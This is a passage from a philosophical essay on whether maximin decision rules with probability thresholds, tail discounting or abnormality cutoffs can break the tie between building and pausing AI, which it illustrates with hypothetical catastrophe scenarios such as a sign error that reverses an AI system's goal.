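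If a list of outcomes is detailed enough, every outcome on it falls below the threshold. This is a problem for the reply, which Smith considers, that people should always prefer the most detailed list because it contains the most information. The man with the drill could distinguish millions of outcomes by the exact amounts of plaster, wood and concrete in the dust. Each would be below the threshold, so he would have none left to calculate with. In the maximin version, the set of live outcomes would be empty and so would have no minimum.

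Lee-Stronach suggested a relative threshold, under which people ignore an outcome only if it is much less probable than another outcome on the list. This threshold always leaves at least one outcome, but it removes none if someone divides the outcomes until all of them are about equally improbable. Barrington (2022) argues in a chapter of the thesis *Deontological decision theory* that a rule for discounting improbable states will inevitably depend on how people divide up the possibilities.

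Another possibility is to pool outcomes that are equally good or bad. That works in the table above only because all the hells there are assumed to be equally bad. Kosonen points out that if every second that passes adds a little value to the world, catastrophes at one o'clock and two o'clock are not equally bad. A chooser could then divide the risk of a deadly pandemic into hours, each with a probability below the cutoff, and ignore all of it.

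Pooling by value can even lead people to rank an option lower because it has improved. Suppose building AI could lead to either of two hells, each with a probability of 0.6 in a million. One would have a trillion victims, and the other would have one victim fewer. Because they aren't equally bad, the chooser considers their probabilities separately, finds both below the cutoff, and ignores both hells. Now suppose an engineer finds a way to spare one victim in the worse hell. The hells are now equally bad, so the chooser adds their probabilities together. The total, 1.2 in a million, is above the cutoff, so the chooser now counts the hells against building.

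### A safer option that ranks no higher

Lundgren and Stefánsson have a simpler example in which a threshold hides an improvement. Options A and B lead to these outcomes in three states of the world:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A is never worse than B and is better in s3, so in decision-theory terms A *dominates* B. But if s3 is less probable than the threshold, a chooser who ignores s3 completely will rank A and B as equal. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no good rule for handling risk can treat a dominated option as equally good.

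They also answer the objection that such neat cases never arise. A committee has to choose paint for a playground and asks a risk analyst to rank the paints only by their effect on health. Two paints are alike except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. In s3, a child with that condition comes to the playground. An analyst who ignores this risk will report that the paints are equally safe, even if the safer one costs no more.

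Plain maximin favours A in this example, because A's minimum is 1 and B's is −1. With the threshold, both minimums are 1 and the options tie. A defender could use the ignored outcomes to break ties, so that the committee chooses the safer paint. This sensible repair would answer Lundgren and Stefánsson's case, but it doesn't help with the option with the two hells. Before the engineer's improvement, the worst outcome that counted for building was extinction, and afterwards it is hell. The improved option therefore still ranks lower, with no tie to break.

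### Discounting the whole tail

These problems arise because the chooser tests outcomes one at a time. Kosonen describes an alternative called *tail discounting*, which develops an idea from Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The chooser lines up an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the two ends of the line, up to a total probability of *t* at each end. Only the bad end matters for maximin. There, an outcome *o* of option *a* is live if

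Pr(an outcome no better than *o* | *a*) ≥ *t*

so the chooser asks how likely it is that things will turn out at least as badly as *o*. The worst live outcome is then what a statistician would call a quantile of the option's possible results. Banks use much the same measure, under the name of value at risk, to say how much they could lose on all but their worst days.

In the four-routes example, building's chance of an outcome at least as bad as hell is 1.6 in a million however many routes someone lists, so describing a hell in more detail can't exclude it from consideration. The hells don't have to be exactly equal either. If the engineer spares one victim, the chance of at least a trillion victims less one stays at 1.2 in a million, so the improvement can't count against building.

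People can't dismiss hell and extinction separately under this rule either. Suppose an option has a 0.3 in a million chance of hell and a 0.9 in a million chance of extinction. Each is below a threshold of 1 in a million, but the chance of extinction or worse is 1.2 in a million, so extinction is live. Kosonen makes a similar point about extinction risks in general, which is that extinction falls outside the ignored tail as long as worse outcomes are likely enough.

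What tail discounting can't do is choose *t*, and the verdict in the four-routes example still depends on it:

| Threshold | Building's worst live outcome | Pausing's worst live outcome | Maximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Hell | Hell | Neither |
| 1.5 in a million | Hell | Lost benefits | Pausing |
| 2 in a million | Extinction | Lost benefits | Pausing |

With a cutoff of 1 in a million, the options tie. With a cutoff of 1.5 in a million, the chooser ignores the hell that could follow from pausing but still counts the one that could follow from building, so maximin favours pausing. With a cutoff of 2 in a million, the chooser ignores both hells. Maximin still favours pausing, because its worst remaining outcome is losing AI's benefits, which is better than extinction, the worst remaining outcome of building.

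Building never wins in this table because it is the riskier option throughout. If the totals were reversed, with 1.2 in a million for building and 1.6 in a million for pausing, the result would be a tie at a threshold of 1 in a million, building at 1.5 and pausing at 2. Nobody knows the chance of a hell to within a few tenths of a millionth or has a good reason to prefer a threshold of 1.5 in a million to one of 2. Tail discounting stops people from changing the verdict by redescribing the outcomes, but they can still change it by choosing a different threshold.

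### Paying to remove an off switch

Kosonen also objects that someone who uses tail discounting can be caught in a *money pump*, a series of offers that leads them to pay for something they could have kept for free. Kosonen makes this objection to tail discounting combined with expected utility, but it also works against the maximin version.

Suppose a government runs a powerful AI system and ignores tails of less than 1 in a million. There is a 1.5 in a million chance that an alarm will sound. If it doesn't, the outcome is worth 1. If it does, the government can switch the system off or leave it on. Switching it off leads to an outcome worth 0, while leaving it on is equally likely to lead to hell or to an outcome worth 1.

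If the alarm sounds, the government will switch the system off. Hell now has a probability of one half, which is far above the threshold. But consider how things look beforehand:

- If the government plans to leave the system on, the chance of hell is 0.75 in a million. The government ignores it, and the worst live outcome is worth 1.
- If it plans to switch the system off, the chance of the outcome worth 0 is 1.5 in a million. That outcome is live, so the worst live outcome is worth 0.

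The government therefore plans to leave the system on, but it knows that it would abandon this plan as soon as the alarm sounded. So when a contractor offers to disable the off switch for a fee of 0.1, the government accepts, because this raises the value of the worst live outcome from 0 to 0.9. Whatever happens next, the government is 0.1 worse off than if it had kept its money and left the switch alone.

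The government could avoid the fee by making its plan and sticking to it, as a defender might suggest. But when the alarm sounds, it would then accept an even chance of hell even though it could still switch the system off, which seems far worse than losing the fee. Plain maximin avoids this problem. A government that ignored probabilities altogether would keep the off switch, because leaving the system on could end in hell and switching it off could not.

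Some drawback of this kind may be unavoidable. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be timid, reckless or non-transitive, and they note that a similar argument applies to suffering. Someone who is *reckless* about suffering would accept many years of it for certain to avoid any chance, however small, of sufficiently many more years. Someone who is *timid* would sometimes turn down a great reduction in the amount of suffering at stake because it made the suffering slightly more likely. Under a *non-transitive* theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

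Plain maximin is reckless, since it recommends a certain century of torment over a one in a trillion chance of two centuries. Adding a threshold makes it timid. With *t* at 1 in a million, the chooser would take a 0.99 in a million chance of a million years of hell over a 1.01 in a million chance of a single day of it. Beckstead and Thomas find both attitudes hard to believe, and think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about suffering. So a critic can't reject the threshold just because it has absurd consequences for probabilities near *t*, since maximin without a threshold also has absurd consequences, and not only near one particular probability.

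### Are cutoffs only for limited minds?

Some small risks seem wrong to ignore wherever the threshold is set. Smith imagines a lottery in which someone draws a ticket at random from a barrel, and an innocent person is put to death if it is the one marked ticket. With enough tickets, the chance of a death falls below any threshold, and below the chance of killing somebody on a drive to the pharmacy. Most people would make that drive to get a friend some painkillers but would refuse to hold the lottery for the same reward. But someone who follows de minimis expected utility must prefer the lottery if it makes the painkillers slightly cheaper.

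Smith takes this as evidence that the size of a probability is the wrong test, and proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal enough to need a special explanation. But holding the lottery means deliberately arranging for a person to die if a certain ticket comes up, and people may object to that whatever they think about small risks in general. If that is why they object, the lottery shows that probability isn't all that matters in ethics, but it doesn't show that a threshold is the wrong way to handle accidents.

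The legal scholar Matthew Adler has a broader objection. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, argues that thresholds have no place in the reasoning of an ideal decision-maker, someone who is fully rational, conscientious and able to calculate without effort. Such a person would divide the expected value of an action into two parts:

Pr(*O*) × (expected value if *O* happens) + (1 − Pr(*O*)) × (expected value if it doesn't)

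The first part receives less weight as *O* becomes less probable, with no jump at any threshold. Ignoring *O* when its probability falls below some threshold can only make the answer less accurate.

Officials can't consider everything, and Adler accepts that some thresholds might be justified as shortcuts. But he thinks nobody has yet explained how to tell a good shortcut from a bad one. Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that the threshold is a shortcut at all, because an official who applies it properly has to add up risks across the whole population and the whole future.

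Adler's argument is persuasive for people who maximise expected value, but followers of maximin don't give an outcome less weight as it becomes less probable. For them, a threshold determines which outcomes to compare, rather than approximating a better calculation they could do with more time. Even a perfect reasoner who used maximin would need some cutoff to break the tie between building and pausing, and maximin gives no basis for choosing where to put it.

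Rethink Priorities offers a different justification, which depends on where the small probabilities come from. A gambler at a well-run casino knows that a roulette wheel has a 1 in 38 chance of stopping on 12. Someone asked to believe a mugger's promise has no model for calculating the odds, only a vague sense that the promise is very unlikely to be true. Rethink Priorities argues that ignoring known chances is hard to defend, as the asteroid case shows, but that ignoring vague ones is easier to defend. The threshold is no longer arbitrary if it is set at the point where a person's evidence becomes too coarse to distinguish one tiny probability from another.

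The chances of hell from building or pausing AI are surely vague. But anyone who accepts this justification has to give up the precise figures that produced the different verdicts above. If nobody has the evidence to distinguish a chance of 0.4 in a million from one of 1.2 in a million, there are no grounds for ignoring the hells that could follow from building AI while counting those that could follow from pausing it. Either all of them count and the options tie, or none of them count and the choice is between extinction and the loss of AI's benefits.

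## Can unrealistic outcomes be left out without using probabilities?

People rarely quote a number when they dismiss a danger. They call it far-fetched or say that nobody has explained how it could happen. Under a *plausibility cutoff*, the chooser likewise leaves out an outcome because it is unrealistic or has no known mechanism, without estimating its probability. This rule would suit a follower of maximin, who could use it to try to break the tie between building and pausing without a probability threshold such as 1 in a million.

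An invented scenario makes it easier to compare the rules that philosophers have proposed. A company trains an AI system to reduce suffering, but a programmer types a plus sign where the code needs a minus. The mistake ends in astronomical suffering if four things happen:

1. The slip reverses the system's goal, so that it tries to increase suffering.
2. Nobody notices, either in testing or afterwards.
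3. The system becomes too powerful to stop.
4. It uses its power to create suffering on a vast scale.

Programmers have accidentally reversed a goal in real systems, though with much milder results. The question is whether the whole chain of events counts as a possible outcome of building AI.

### Realistic outcomes

Gardiner requires outcomes to be "realistic", which is the simplest and vaguest plausibility cutoff. Under it, the chooser considers only credible threats, but Gardiner did not say what makes a threat credible.

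Gardiner wanted the condition partly to answer critics such as the economist John Harsanyi, who joked that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit them, or get married, because the marriage might end in disaster. But those outcomes are realistic, so the condition doesn't exclude them. It excludes a day off work leading to a world war, but to explain why people may cross the street, Gardiner has to rely on his other conditions. Maximin doesn't apply to pedestrians under those conditions, for example because they have a fair idea of the odds and care about reaching the other side.

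The reversed goal is harder to classify than either of these. A programmer who sees sign errors every week may call it realistic, while someone who looks at the whole chain of events may call it science fiction. Gardiner's condition gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a more specific proposal by the philosopher David Resnik. He thinks people should take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible, and that a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it. Such arguments can appeal to precedent, to analogy, or to how well the threat fits with other knowledge, among other things. The coding slip has precedents, and there are analogies for it going unnoticed, since bugs in ordinary software sometimes survive for years. But there is no precedent for an AI system that nobody can stop. Good arguments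 for the early steps surely can't make up for weak arguments for the later ones, because every step has to happen.

Resnik also insists that a plausible threat need not be even minimally probable. People may accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible. If he is right, his standard could keep some outcomes that a probability threshold would remove, including some of the hells a chooser most wants to exclude.

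### A mechanism that people understand

The philosopher Henry Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, has a stricter standard, which he developed for climate change. He argues that people ought to act promptly against a danger when

- the possible losses are massive;
- the mechanism that would cause them is well understood, and the conditions it needs are accumulating;
- preventing them would not cost too much.

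The middle condition is Shue's *anti-paranoia requirement*: scientists have to know how the disaster would come about and also see the ingredients coming together. Once a danger meets this requirement, Shue thinks people should stop asking how probable it is. He stresses that an unknown probability is not necessarily a small one.

The reversed goal would probably fail this requirement for now. Any programmer can explain how a wrong sign reverses a goal, and companies keep making more capable systems, so some of the conditions are accumulating. But nobody has a well-understood account of how such a system would become impossible to stop and then cause astronomical suffering.

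Shue could still hold that people shouldn't ignore it, because he offers his three conditions as jointly *sufficient* for action. A danger that meets all three demands a response, but a danger that fails one may demand a response for some other reason. Using the anti-paranoia requirement as a cutoff for maximin turns it into a necessary condition, which is a much stronger claim that Shue doesn't make.

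His own main example shows why the stronger claim is risky. In 1978 the glaciologist J. H. Mercer suggested that losing West Antarctica's ice would probably be the first disastrous result of continued fossil fuel use. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not consider a collapse of the ice sheet likely in the 21st century. In 2014 researchers reported that the collapse was already irreversible, although it would probably take another 200 to 300 years. One of the 2014 papers suggested that the ice may have started coming loose several decades earlier. The last opportunity to prevent a disaster can therefore pass before most people recognise the danger. Somebody who counts an outcome only after seeing its conditions accumulate may do so too late, and this could happen much faster with software than with ice.

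Shue's cost condition is also hard to apply to AI. If pausing could itself lead to astronomical suffering, its cost might be excessive, in which case Shue's conditions would no longer require it. The conditions therefore give a clear answer only if the chooser has already decided not to count the astronomical suffering that could follow from one of the two options.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher who defends precaution, requires less evidence than Shue. His basic rule, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes it, has the same three parts as Manson's analysis. In one version, the harm is a catastrophe, and the knowledge condition is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the technology could cause it. This version is Manson's catastrophe principle with a higher standard of evidence than mere possibility.

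A mechanism can be plausible even if it isn't fully understood and its conditions aren't accumulating. The reversed goal would pass if scientists could describe each step in a way that fits what they know about AI. A story in which the system "becomes all-powerful" would fail because it doesn't explain how that happens.

Steel also has a method for deciding how much evidence to require. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the decision-maker first sets a safety target, then chooses the least demanding knowledge condition that can be applied consistently. A version of the rule is inconsistent if it recommends both for and against the same precaution. Manson's catastrophe principle fails this test because it forbids both building and pausing, so the decision-maker has to demand better evidence until the rule forbids only one of them.

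This avoids choosing an arbitrary standard, which is an advantage over a threshold of 1 in a million. But it can exclude plausible outcomes. Suppose scientists have good evidence for a route to hell under pausing and slightly better evidence for one under building. The decision-maker has to raise the standard until only the route under building meets it, and then ignores the danger under pausing despite the good evidence for it. If the evidence for both is equally good, no standard will separate them.

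### Who has to prove what

Some outcomes have no good evidence for or against them. The philosopher Gregor Betz, who has studied how scientists can forecast without probabilities, distinguishes possibilities that somebody has shown to be consistent with what we know from possibilities that nobody has yet refuted. We leave out every outcome that nobody has investigated if we count only the first kind, and include them all if we also count the second.

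The easiest way to show that an outcome is consistent with what we know is to point to something like it that has already happened. Otherwise, someone has to model how it could happen and show that the model's assumptions could all be true together. Refuting a possibility means finding a fact or a law that rules it out. For example, a hell with infinitely many victims might conflict with physical limits on matter and energy, but a hell with a trillion victims is harder to rule out. For the reversed goal, nobody has yet shown either that the whole chain could happen or that it couldn't.

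The burden of proof therefore depends on which of Betz's two kinds of possibility counts. People who fear the reversed goal have to show that it could happen if only demonstrated possibilities count, but if every unrefuted possibility counts, people who want to dismiss it have to show that it couldn't.

Who has the burden of proof also affects what people try to find out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alessandra Arcuri argues that if products count as safe until somebody proves otherwise, companies have a reason to avoid studying their dangers. Requiring companies to show that a product is safe, to some agreed standard, gives them a reason to investigate. Arcuri suggests sharing the burden, so that opponents provide some evidence of serious harm and proponents provide information about the activity.

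It is less clear who should bear the burden of proof when the choice is between building and pausing AI. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners agreed on in 1998, puts it on the proponent of an activity. AI companies are clearly proponents of an activity, but a government that halts a whole industry is also acting. Hansson's demand for symmetry suggests that the same standard should apply to both sides' worst cases.

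If every unrefuted possibility counts for both options, the tie is likely to survive. If only demonstrated possibilities count, hell may be excluded from both options, but nobody has fully shown that AI could cause human extinction either. A chooser who also excludes extinction might be comparing a serious accident under building with millions of deaths under pausing from diseases that AI would have cured. Maximin could then favour building. An advocate of pausing who wants to exclude hell therefore needs a standard that still counts extinction.

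### Outcomes that need a special explanation

Smith has worked out a more exact alternative, in which the chooser ignores an outcome if it would be abnormal enough. An outcome is abnormal in his sense if it would need a special explanation, which is different from being rare. If a bus ride that normally takes no more than 20 minutes takes an hour, there must be some explanation, such as a breakdown or roadworks. A poker player who loses to a better hand while holding three of a kind may be unlucky, but the loss needs no special explanation, because the cards could just as easily have fallen that way as any other. On this *normic* account of risk, the more explanation an outcome would need, the lower its risk.

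Smith assigns each outcome a degree of abnormality, written ab. The most normal outcomes have degree 0, the next most normal have degree 1, and so on. Something impossible has an infinite degree. For any two possibilities *X* and *Y*,

- ab(*X* or *Y*) = the lower of ab(*X*) and ab(*Y*)
- ab(*X* and *Y*) = ab(*Y*) + ab(*X* given *Y*)

To explain why "*X* or *Y*" is true, we need to explain only one of them, so the degree of "*X* or *Y*" is that of whichever needs less explanation. To explain why both are true, we need to explain *Y* and then whatever *X* adds. These degrees clearly don't add up as probabilities do, though whether they are still probabilities in some form is a separate question.

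Smith uses the degrees to decide which outcomes to ignore, then weights the rest by probability in the usual way. A follower of maximin can skip the weighting and take the option *a* with the highest value of

min { u(*o*) : *o* ∈ O(*a*) and ab(*o* given *a*) ≤ *t* }

where *t* is now the highest degree of abnormality that still counts. No probability appears at any stage.

This solves the problem of blue and brown asbestos. A release of blue or brown dust is exactly as abnormal as a release of whichever colour is less abnormal, so if the danger as a whole counts, at least one colour counts too. For the same reason, nobody can exclude the hells of building AI by dividing them into many routes. Nor can sparing one victim make two hells count that didn't count before, since combining them gives an outcome no more normal than the more normal of the two.

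How finely outcomes are divided can still matter in another way. The outcome "the system fails" may be live because it includes a harmless power cut, even though a failure that leads to hell would be remote. Smith proves that for any list there is a more detailed one that no further division will affect, so the chooser needs a list at least that detailed.

The account also explains what is wrong with the lottery in which an innocent person dies if somebody draws the marked ticket. Some ticket has to come up, so "one of the tickets is drawn" has degree 0. If all the tickets are equally normal, each must also have degree 0, because the degree of the whole is the lowest degree among its parts. Adding a billion blank tickets doesn't change the marked ticket's degree. A fatal accident on a short drive has a higher degree, because something has to go wrong first, such as the brakes failing. A person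 can therefore ignore the accident but not the lottery death, even if the accident is more probable.

Smith admits that the same arithmetic causes trouble when many small dangers combine. Suppose 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any one fails. Engineers have checked each support, so each failure would be abnormal. The collapse is as abnormal as the least abnormal single failure, so somebody moving into the building could ignore it. But if each support has a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a collapse is about 64%.

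He considers a rule that ignores an outcome only if it is both abnormal and improbable. He finds that this doesn't help, because somebody could divide the collapse into many versions, each too improbable to count. Kosonen's tail discounting would prevent that, but it requires probabilities, so adopting it would give up the main attraction of the normic account.

### The dispute over abnormal risks

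In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three objections. The first reuses their playground example, but the child's genetic condition is extremely abnormal instead of rare. If the analyst ignores this child, the safer paint and the more dangerous one still rank equally.

Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* that someone who may ignore the child may also regard the paints as equal. For readers who find this hard to accept, he suggests breaking such ties by ordinary expected utility, counting every outcome. Someone who follows maximin and has no probabilities would have to break them by comparing the worst of the ignored outcomes.

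Lundgren and Stefánsson then argue that some abnormal dangers are worth guarding against. Diabetes and Addison's disease are abnormal by definition, yet doctors can treat them effectively. An abnormal danger may even be common. If a paint caused cancer only in people with an abnormal but widespread condition, the chooser could ignore a high probability that someone would die.

Smith answers the medical examples by pointing out that abnormality depends on the evidence. Diabetes may need a special explanation in a person we know nothing about, but not in someone with the symptoms. Lundgren and Stefánsson anticipate this reply and mention Lyme disease, which may show no clear signs early on. Smith thinks that someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore Lyme disease when booking a holiday. That seems right about the holiday, but less convincing where an easy precaution would remove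 the danger.

The last objection is that the worst cases may be the easiest to ignore. High levels of radon, for example, are more harmful than ordinary levels but also more abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson think it is clear that nobody should ignore the most extreme risks.

Smith denies that high radon levels would be abnormal in this case. A high reading wouldn't need a special explanation just because building materials are known to release little radon on average. If inspectors had thoroughly tested the materials and found them safe, a high reading *would* need one, and people might then be entitled to ignore that possibility. Smith accepts that even very severe outcomes can sometimes be ignored for this reason. Suppose the road to one grocer passes some diplomatic buildings, and a crash there could stop an envoy from preventing a nuclear war. Smith thinks a shopper may ignore the possibility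 of war and just compare the grocers' prices.

A follower of maximin who wants to break the tie has to agree with Smith on this point. If the most extreme outcomes always count, building and pausing both still include hells, and no cutoff can help. But Smith's theory says only that people *may* ignore abnormal outcomes, not that they must. One official could reasonably ignore every abnormal hell and favour pausing because building risks extinction, while another could reasonably count them all and find a tie. Settling a public dispute would require a reason why everyone *must* ignore the same outcomes.

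### How much of the world would have to change?

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard proposes a different measure. In a passage quoted in *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk*, he compares possible worlds by "how much needs to change in the actual world" to reach them. On this *modal* account, the risk of an event is high if it happens in some world very like ours, and low if it happens only in worlds that differ greatly from ours. A world where you win a lottery is close to ours, however many tickets there are, because only the draw has to go differently.

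*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* objects that a technology which transforms society produces a world very unlike ours, so the modal account makes every such transformation a low risk by definition. People who worry about AI would hardly accept that an AI catastrophe is a low risk because the world would be so different afterwards. The objection succeeds if closeness depends on how different the world ends up, but it is weaker if closeness depends on how large a change is needed to get there. A single mistyped character is a tiny change, even if it eventually leads to astronomical suffering. Pritchard's wording doesn't clearly exclude either reading, and the reversed goal could be remote on the first and close on the second.

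A further objection, which the same paper takes from Smith, is more damaging for anyone who has to decide, because they may not know which worlds are close. A homeowner told to drill only if there is no asbestos in any close world could fairly reply that he doesn't even know whether there is asbestos in the actual one. The company has the same problem with the wrong sign. The world in which the sign reverses the goal is very close if the mistake is already in the code, and further away if it isn't and several careful people would have to make mistakes to put it there. The company can't tell which is true without inspecting the code, and it needs a theory of risk because an inspection could miss a mistake.

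### Is the reversed goal abnormal?

On the normic account, the answer depends on which step of the chain we ask about. Calling a wrong sign abnormal because competent programmers usually get signs right raises the same problem as the 20 supports. If an error in any given line of a million-line program would be abnormal, then "at least one line is wrong" would be just as abnormal, even though every experienced programmer expects bugs in a program of that size.

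The sensible response is to accept that some bug or other is normal. If a wrong sign needs no more explanation than any other bug, the reasoning about the lottery applies, and the wrong sign has degree 0. Making the program longer won't change that.

Failing to notice the mistake afterwards is different. If the company has thoroughly tested the system for reversed goals, that failure would need a special explanation, just as high radon levels would in materials that inspectors had passed. If the company has only a good safety record, or has never run such a test, the failure would need much less explanation. The tests also have to be independent of the mistake. If a programmer copied the wrong formula into the test, no special explanation would be needed for the reversed system to pass.

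We can add the degrees along the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that going unnoticed and becoming too powerful to stop each add 1. Once a system with the goal of increasing suffering has that much power, we need no further explanation for why it creates suffering, so the last step adds 0. Pausing has a similar route to hell, in which a secret laboratory breaks the pause and makes the same mistake. Suppose that breaking the pause also adds 1, and that neither option has a more normal route to hell.

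| | Building | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
| **A laboratory breaks the pause** | not needed | 1 |
| **A slip reverses the goal** | 0 | 0 |
| **Nobody notices** | 1 | 1 |
| **The system becomes too powerful to stop** | 1 | 1 |
| **It creates vast suffering** | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 2 | 3 |

If the chooser counts only outcomes up to degree 1, hell is excluded for both building and pausing. With a limit of degree 2, hell counts as a possible outcome of building but not of pausing, so maximin favours pausing. With a limit of degree 3, hell counts for both, and the options tie. Someone still has to choose the limit, and choosing 2 rather than 3 is no easier to justify than a probability cutoff of 1 in a million.

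One could also dispute the individual degrees. A secret laboratory might skip the tests to avoid attention. Its failure to notice the wrong sign would then need no special explanation, and pausing's total would fall to 2, the same as building's. An advocate of building could also argue that governments break agreements so often that a broken pause should have degree 0.

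## Does a cutoff bring probabilities back in?

Degrees of abnormality and known mechanisms do not look like probabilities, but a critic may suspect that anyone who uses them is still judging how likely things are. Gardiner's version of maximin, for example, applies only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities and the outcomes are realistic. Suppose an official thinks it realistic that an AI system will escape control, but unrealistic that a day off work will start a world war. The official must have some evidence for treating the two differently. The critic can argue that evidence that an outcome is realistic also supports at least a rough probability for it. If so, anyone who knows which outcomes are realistic already has rough probabilities, and the two conditions can never both hold.

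The philosopher Dominic Roser has made this charge in debates about climate policy. He distinguishes objective probabilities, which are features of the world, from epistemic ones, which express how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and subjective ones, which express how strongly somebody believes it. Objective probabilities may be missing for a new technology, but Roser thinks policy-makers need the other two kinds and almost always have them. Nearly anything can serve as evidence, including scientists' record of forecasting long-term trends and even their tone of voice when they discuss a danger.

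*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise, disputed probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgments, and they can't avoid this when doing nothing is also an option. The paper adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true of AI disasters in general, but it doesn't give a probability for astronomical suffering.

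Gardiner's wording also covers choosers who have probabilities but good reason to discount them sharply. Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher who defends precaution, reads the condition this way. On this reading, the two conditions are compatible, because an official may have enough evidence to call the collapse of an ice sheet a real possibility without knowing whether its chance is nearer 1% or 18%. Roser would reply that poor probabilities are still worth using when they are the best available.

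Sunstein's answer to Friedman applies here too. He illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist estimates the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Hardly anyone would act on that estimate. But Norway is surely more likely to be a democracy in 3000 than a colony of Luxembourg, and a cutoff may need only comparisons like that one.

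### What the charge could mean

The claim that a cutoff brings probabilities back in could mean that a cutoff requires numerical probabilities. It could also mean that a cutoff requires only a ranking of outcomes by plausibility, which amounts to a probability judgment, or that a cutoff behaves like a probability threshold regardless of how the chooser thinks about it.

Applying a threshold of 1 in a million requires a probability for each outcome, or at least an upper limit on it. Under pure Knightian uncertainty the chooser has neither, so they can't show that any possible outcome falls below the threshold. Anyone who combines maximin with a probability threshold therefore can't claim to have no probabilities. But an official who applies Steel's standard only asks scientists whether they have a plausible mechanism, and they can answer without giving a number.

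A defender of maximin who does no more than rank outcomes by likelihood still lets probabilities back in, though imprecise ones. Stewart considers choosers who judge some events at least as likely as others but may not be able to compare every pair. If their comparisons obey certain rules, there is a set of probability functions such that one event ranks at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high a probability as the second. Such choosers behave as if they had all these probability functions and couldn't decide between them.

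Smith's ranking by abnormality breaks one of the rules. Suppose a given year will bring a war, a plague or neither, but not both. If the war is more probable than the plague, then "war or neither" must be more probable than "plague or neither", because adding "neither" raises both probabilities by the same amount. Suppose also that the war has an abnormality of 1, the plague 2 and a quiet year 0. The war is then more normal than the plague, yet "war or neither" and "plague or neither" both have an abnormality of 0. No probability function, or set of probability functions, produces that pattern.

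### Joining unlikely outcomes

Two different rankings could still lead people to leave out the same outcomes. A simple test for this is to take two outcomes that a cutoff removes and join them with "or". For a probability threshold *t* and an abnormality limit *d*,

- Pr(*X*) < *t* and Pr(*Y*) < *t* do not guarantee that Pr(*X* or *Y*) < *t*;
- ab(*X*) > *d* and ab(*Y*) > *d* do guarantee that ab(*X* or *Y*) > *d*.

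The example of blue and brown asbestos dust showed that two outcomes can each be improbable enough to ignore even though the probability that one or the other happens is above the threshold. This can't happen with degrees of abnormality, because "*X* or *Y*" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so if both are abnormal enough to ignore, "*X* or *Y*" is too.

On a short list, a probability threshold and an abnormality limit can remove the same outcomes. Suppose one outcome is normal and has a probability of 98%, and two others are abnormal and have probabilities of 1% each. A threshold of 5% then removes the two abnormal outcomes, as an abnormality limit does, whether they are counted separately or combined. But no single threshold can match Smith's cutoff in every case. His account lets people ignore the collapse of the roof with 20 supports, even though its chance is about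 64%. A threshold high enough to exclude that collapse would also exclude both heads and tails on a fair coin toss, and Smith's account counts both.

A cutoff that requires a known mechanism also passes the test. If scientists know of no mechanism for *X* and none for *Y*, they know of none for "*X* or *Y*". The everyday word "realistic" does not pass, because an engineer might call it unrealistic that one particular bolt on a bridge will fail this year but realistic that one of its 100,000 bolts will. So Gardiner's condition, if left this vague, may well be an implicit probability threshold, while Smith's and Steel's standards are not.

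They avoid being thresholds by ignoring how small dangers add up, which is not in itself an advantage. Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson have criticised the normic account on this ground. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that reinterpreting the account, especially what it means for a risk to be maximal, can avoid their criticisms "to an extent".

Therefore, not every cutoff is a probability threshold. But the tests that make it abnormal for a company to overlook a reversed goal also make that oversight improbable, so a chooser who sorts outcomes by abnormality usually has enough information to estimate a rough probability and is declining to use it.

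### Why treat 1.1 in a million like one half?

This leads to a harder objection. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million. A follower of maximin ignores a hell with a probability of 0.9 in a million but counts one with a probability of 1.1 in a million, and gives it the same effect on the choice as a hell with a probability of one half. Someone who can tell 0.9 in a million from 1.1 in a million can certainly tell 1.1 in a million from one half, so it is unclear why they would rely on probabilities for the small difference but not for the enormous one.

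If building had a 1.1 in a million chance of hell and pausing had an even chance of an equally bad one, maximin with this threshold would rank them as equal. Yet almost anybody who believed those figures would build, and would pause if the figures were reversed.

Replacing probabilities with degrees of abnormality doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a chooser excludes a hell of degree 3 but counts one of degree 2. The chooser can also tell degree 2 from degree 0, yet maximin counts a hell that would need two special explanations as heavily as one that would need none. Smith's theory avoids this problem because he weights the remaining outcomes by probability. The problem comes from combining a cutoff with maximin, which doesn't allow weights.

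Hopster answers a related criticism, that precaution depends too much on where the line falls and too little on any other probabilities. He holds that the line reasonably separates evidence that calls for precaution from evidence that doesn't, and that there are clear cases on both sides even if the line is vague. His answer explains why people might want a line, but not why everything past it should count equally.

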